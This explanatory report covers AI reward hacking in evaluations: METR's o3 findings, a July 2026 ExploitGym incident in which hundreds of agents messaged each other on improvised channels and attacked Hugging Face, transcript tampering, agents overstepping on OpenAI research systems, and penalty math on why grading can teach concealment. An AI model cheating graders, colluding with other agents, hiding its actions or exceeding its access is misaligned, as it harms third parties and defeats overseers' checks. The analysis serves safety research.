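METR didn't use the scores on these tasks to train o3, so the cheating must have come from something o3 had learned earlier, either a set of tricks or a more general tendency to look for what a grader will accept. In one task, o3 often tried to read an answer file that didn't exist, which slightly favours the set of tricks. METR counted this as reward hacking because training could have instilled the habit, though o3 may have misunderstood the task.

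How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the test. METR found cheating in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, its collection of mostly software tasks, but more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, its AI research tasks, or in over 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that o3 may have cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring function, which made the function easier to get around and may have prompted it to try. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder.

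These rates are probably too low. METR looked for cheating by inspecting unusually high scores and by having another model read the runs, and people checked whatever either method flagged. On one set of runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first method found three cheats and the second found four, with two on both lists. If each method missed cheats independently of the other, the best estimate of the total would be 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, one more than the five found. But a subtle cheat that barely raises the score could easily escape both methods, and the numbers are too small for a precise estimate.

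Other evaluators have had the same problem. The US standards agency NIST reports that Scale AI, a testing company, caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made versions of common benchmarks that no model could solve honestly, so any passing score was evidence of cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

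NIST defines cheating by what the evaluator intended, whether or not the model understood that intent. This is sensible for deciding whether a score measures what it should. A model that finds a bug fix in a project's later history hasn't shown that it can fix the bug, even if it thought looking there was allowed. But a cheating rate based on this definition includes honest misunderstandings, so it doesn't measure what models are trying to do.

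### Why agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Its test, ExploitGym, gave each agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent had to exploit to obtain a secret string called a *flag*. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face's servers. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release.

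Many of the agents had tasks they couldn't solve. According to OpenAI's technical report (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that came up in the agents' messages. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' messages and written reasoning on behalf of METR and Redwood Research. They found that the agents worked out within hours how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into its target. An agent could then have submitted the flag and stopped, but under the instructions, anyone who didn't use the intended weakness would fail. The agents concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would check for this by reading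 the transcript, the record of what each agent had done.

The agents therefore spent days looking for ways to make a false solution look genuine. They searched Hugging Face because records of other ExploitGym runs might show how the scorer worked. But OpenAI's scorer never read the transcripts, and any agent that submitted the calculated flag would have received full marks. An unattributed statement quoted in the newsletter EHO Musings likewise says that OpenAI's scorer differed from the published one, and adds that the effort did not improve the agents' scores.

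### What the agents were after

Semafor's *OpenAI agent hacks another AI startup in security test* (2026) recounts that OpenAI first gave a simpler account, in which an agent became "hyperfocused" on its score and correctly guessed that Hugging Face held the answers. Hugging Face similarly concluded that the whole intrusion was, to the agent, "an attempt to cheat the evaluation", as quoted by the security company ZeroPath. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told readers that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved rather cautiously. OpenAI's technical report also describes the agents as looking for solutions online.

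Wijk and colleagues agree that the agents wanted to pass the test, but conclude that they cared more about learning how the scorer worked than about stealing answers. Many agents were already confident that their task had no genuine solution, and they could already calculate the flag. This reading has the best support because it draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' reasoning as well as their messages. Hugging Face presumably saw only what the agents did on its own systems.

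Looking up answers could be a habit the agents learned in training, where OpenAI found that most cheating consisted of finding answers on public websites or in a program's version history. Studying the scorer is harder to explain as a habit, because an agent that only repeated what it had done in training would have had no reason to hold back a correct flag. These agents held it back because of a false belief about grading. The incident therefore resembles Højmark and colleagues' experiment, except that nobody gave a second group of agents the opposite belief.

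Even so, a desire for a high score doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own attempts but might help the others. Recruiting agents looked for volunteers with little of their working budget left, and told some that they had no score to lose because their transcripts already showed the calculated flag. These volunteers had little or nothing to lose by helping, but an agent that cared only about its own score would still have gained nothing from it.

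OpenAI suggests that this behavior came from training. It trains its models to work together through an official messaging tool, but it found that agents had occasionally improvised other channels during training and that this had been reinforced. This and the rewarded cheating make the agents look more like what Redwood Research calls a kludge, a patchwork of tendencies that had each worked before, than like systems with one overriding goal.

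OpenAI also found specific cheats that training had rewarded. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library by sending inputs to a hidden copy and observing the outputs. The agent found a way to access the hidden copy itself, submitted it as its own work and was rewarded. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time directly and was also rewarded. Cheating and unauthorized probing of this kind became more common during training runs that contributed to the incident.

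This is the most direct evidence that rewards in training contributed to the attack. But it is OpenAI's reconstruction of its own training, and there was no comparison model trained without the mistaken rewards. Wijk and colleagues couldn't check the reconstruction because OpenAI had limited their investigation to the incident, excluding how the behaviour arose. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model some of the attacking agents ran on, to read most of the transcripts, and they couldn't rule out that its summaries misled them.

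The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell is sceptical of more dramatic interpretations of the recent incidents. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American, tracing the incidents to the old problem of reward hacking. This is a fair warning against inventing a hidden agenda, since the July evidence can be explained without one. But her explanation leaves out that the instructions allowed only one way to obtain the flag, and that agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds.

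Evidence about deception is less settled. OpenAI and the outside investigators both found that agents who wanted to disguise their transcripts aimed to fool the automatic scorer and showed little sign of wanting to fool people. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its graders or monitors saw. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale alterations in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI gave them, all of which appeared to be tests. *AI作弊不稀奇，它还懂“抗拒从严，回家过年”* (2026), a Chinese news article from 凤凰网, describes another OpenAI report, from November, about five agents that gained control of parts of OpenAI's research systems. Some knew they had overstepped and continued. Some worried that a human reviewer would notice, but reasoned that scoring was automatic and that they didn't need to volunteer anything.

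### When honesty and a failed cheat score the same

Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two coauthors examined how the July test graded its agents. They found that an agent that couldn't solve its task received the same failing mark whether it admitted this or got caught cheating, according to the Romanian news site Financiarul, which was reporting on a Fortune article of October 2026. Knox thinks this is probably one of the reasons for the agents' behaviour.

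Suppose that on an impossible task, undetected cheating scores 1, while detected cheating and an honest admission of failure both score 0. If the grader detects cheating with probability *d*, cheating scores 1 − *d* on average, which is never less than the score for honesty. Even with a 90% chance of detection, cheating averages 0.1.

Now let the grader subtract a penalty *p* from the score of every cheat it catches. Honesty does better if

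(1 − d) − d · p < 0, which means p > (1 − d) / d.

For a 90% chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11.

| Chance of detection | Average score for cheating without a penalty | Penalty needed to make honesty better |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | More than 0.01 |
| 90% | 0.10 | More than 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.50 | More than 1 |
| 10% | 0.90 | More than 9 |

A grader could also give credit for admitting failure. If cheating is detected 90% of the time, any credit above 0.1 makes admitting failure score higher on average than cheating. A model would also do better to report failure than to submit an answer it thought had less than a 10% chance of being right, which may be what its designers want.

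When admitting failure scores the same as getting caught cheating, training can discourage honesty. This can happen with the method used in Çağatan and Zhao's gridworlds, which compares several attempts at the same task. Suppose an agent makes four attempts, admitting failure in two, getting caught cheating in one and cheating undetected in one. The scores are 0, 0, 0 and 1, with an average of 0.25, so the algorithm encourages the undetected cheating and discourages the other three attempts equally, including the two admissions. With a penalty of 1 for getting caught, the scores become 0, 0, −1 and 1, and the average is 0. Training then neither encourages nor discourages the admissions, and it discourages the detected cheating but still encourages the undetected cheating.

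The July test was an evaluation, so its marks didn't train the agents. The marks could have influenced the agents only through what the agents believed about them, although similar marking in training could have had an earlier effect. The agents expected to fail if the scorer caught them, but they could also expect to fail if they gave up, so by their own understanding of the rules they had nothing to lose by cheating. A larger penalty might have deterred them if the instructions had announced it. It couldn't have changed the marks, because the scorer never read transcripts and so couldn't detect this kind of cheating.

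### Why a penalty may teach concealment

In the formula, the chance of detection is fixed, but a model can often change it. Suppose a crude cheat has a 90% chance of detection and a careful one has a 10% chance. With a penalty of 0.2, the crude cheat averages 0.1 − 0.18 = −0.08, so the penalty makes it worse than honesty. The careful cheat averages 0.9 − 0.02 = 0.88, which is still far better than honesty. Only a penalty above 9 would make careful cheating worse than honesty.

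Training can take this path only if the model at some point tries the careful cheat, as with any other behaviour that reward might strengthen. METR thinks the danger is real. It cites experiments by Baker and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues in which strong training pressure led models to get around a monitor instead of giving up cheating. OpenAI has also found that training a model not to exploit a task can make it cheat in ways harder to detect. METR calls this only "some empirical evidence" and would like more experiments. In METR's worst case, a model would learn to leave all its misaligned reasoning out of what it writes, including reasoning unrelated to cheating.

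The July incident is weaker evidence. At least 20% of the agents in Wijk and colleagues' data expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts because they expected the scorer to read them. Expecting a check was enough to make concealment attractive, even though getting caught would have been no worse for them than giving up. The incident doesn't show what a penalty in training would have taught them.

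METR prefers to use a monitor to find flaws in the scoring and then fix them without punishing the model. If a fix works, the model gains nothing by hiding the cheat, because the cheat scores 0 either way. But the developers still have to notice the cheat first. METR therefore sees some value in o3's openness about what it was doing, and warns that if such obvious cheating disappeared, evaluators would have to look harder before concluding that the problem was gone.

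### How common is it?

Published rates are hard to interpret because they measure very different things. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, is the largest collection of complaints from ordinary use, with 3,607 reports of misbehaving AI agents. The reports come from public posts on sites such as GitHub, where programmers report faults, and the discussion forum Hacker News. A language model sorted the reports into categories, and one report can belong to several.

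The model labelled 217 reports, or 6.0%, as reward hacking. It also applied 87 labels for faked measurements and 45 for tampering with tests, which many people would also call reward hacking. Even if none of these overlapped, the total would be 349 reports, or just under 10%. Overeagerness was a much more common label, applied to 43.4% of the reports. The model rated the harm as negligible or minor in nearly four fifths of cases and as severe in 3.4%.

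Nobody has verified the reports. The 6.0% is a share of complaints, and we don't know how many agent runs produced them, so it can't tell us how often agents hack their rewards. A programmer will notice a deleted folder immediately but may never discover that an agent wrote the expected answers into a program, so complaints probably under-represent the more successful cheats. Users also can't see what rewards a model received in training, so when they report that an agent faked a test result, readers can't tell whether training rewarded that behavior or the agent made a mistake. The collection is more useful for finding cases to investigate than for measuring how often reward hacking happens.

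Controlled tests at least count the attempts. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan compared leading models on 25 scenarios that gave them a chance to raise their score without completing the task. The Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg gives these results:

| Model | Reported reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
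| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

A single failure in 25 scenarios would be 4%, so a rate of 0.8% must come from repeated runs or partial scores. Repeating the runs makes a model's rate on these scenarios more precise without making the scenarios more representative. If Gray Swan added one scenario in which GPT-6.2 Astra always cheated and the Claude models never did, and gave each scenario equal weight, Astra's rate would rise to 4.6% and theirs would fall to 3.9%. The order of the best three models could therefore depend on the choice of a single scenario. The gap between them and the bottom two is much too large for one scenario to reverse, although o3's rate in METR's results ranged from under 1% to over 30% depending on the kind of task.

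A rate may also be low because the model detects that it is being tested. Financiarul reports that when Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra, the model's reasoning identified the situation as an evaluation in about 41 to 51% of cases. If GPT-6.2 Astra also detects tests and cheats less when it does, its rate in ordinary use could be higher than 0.8%.
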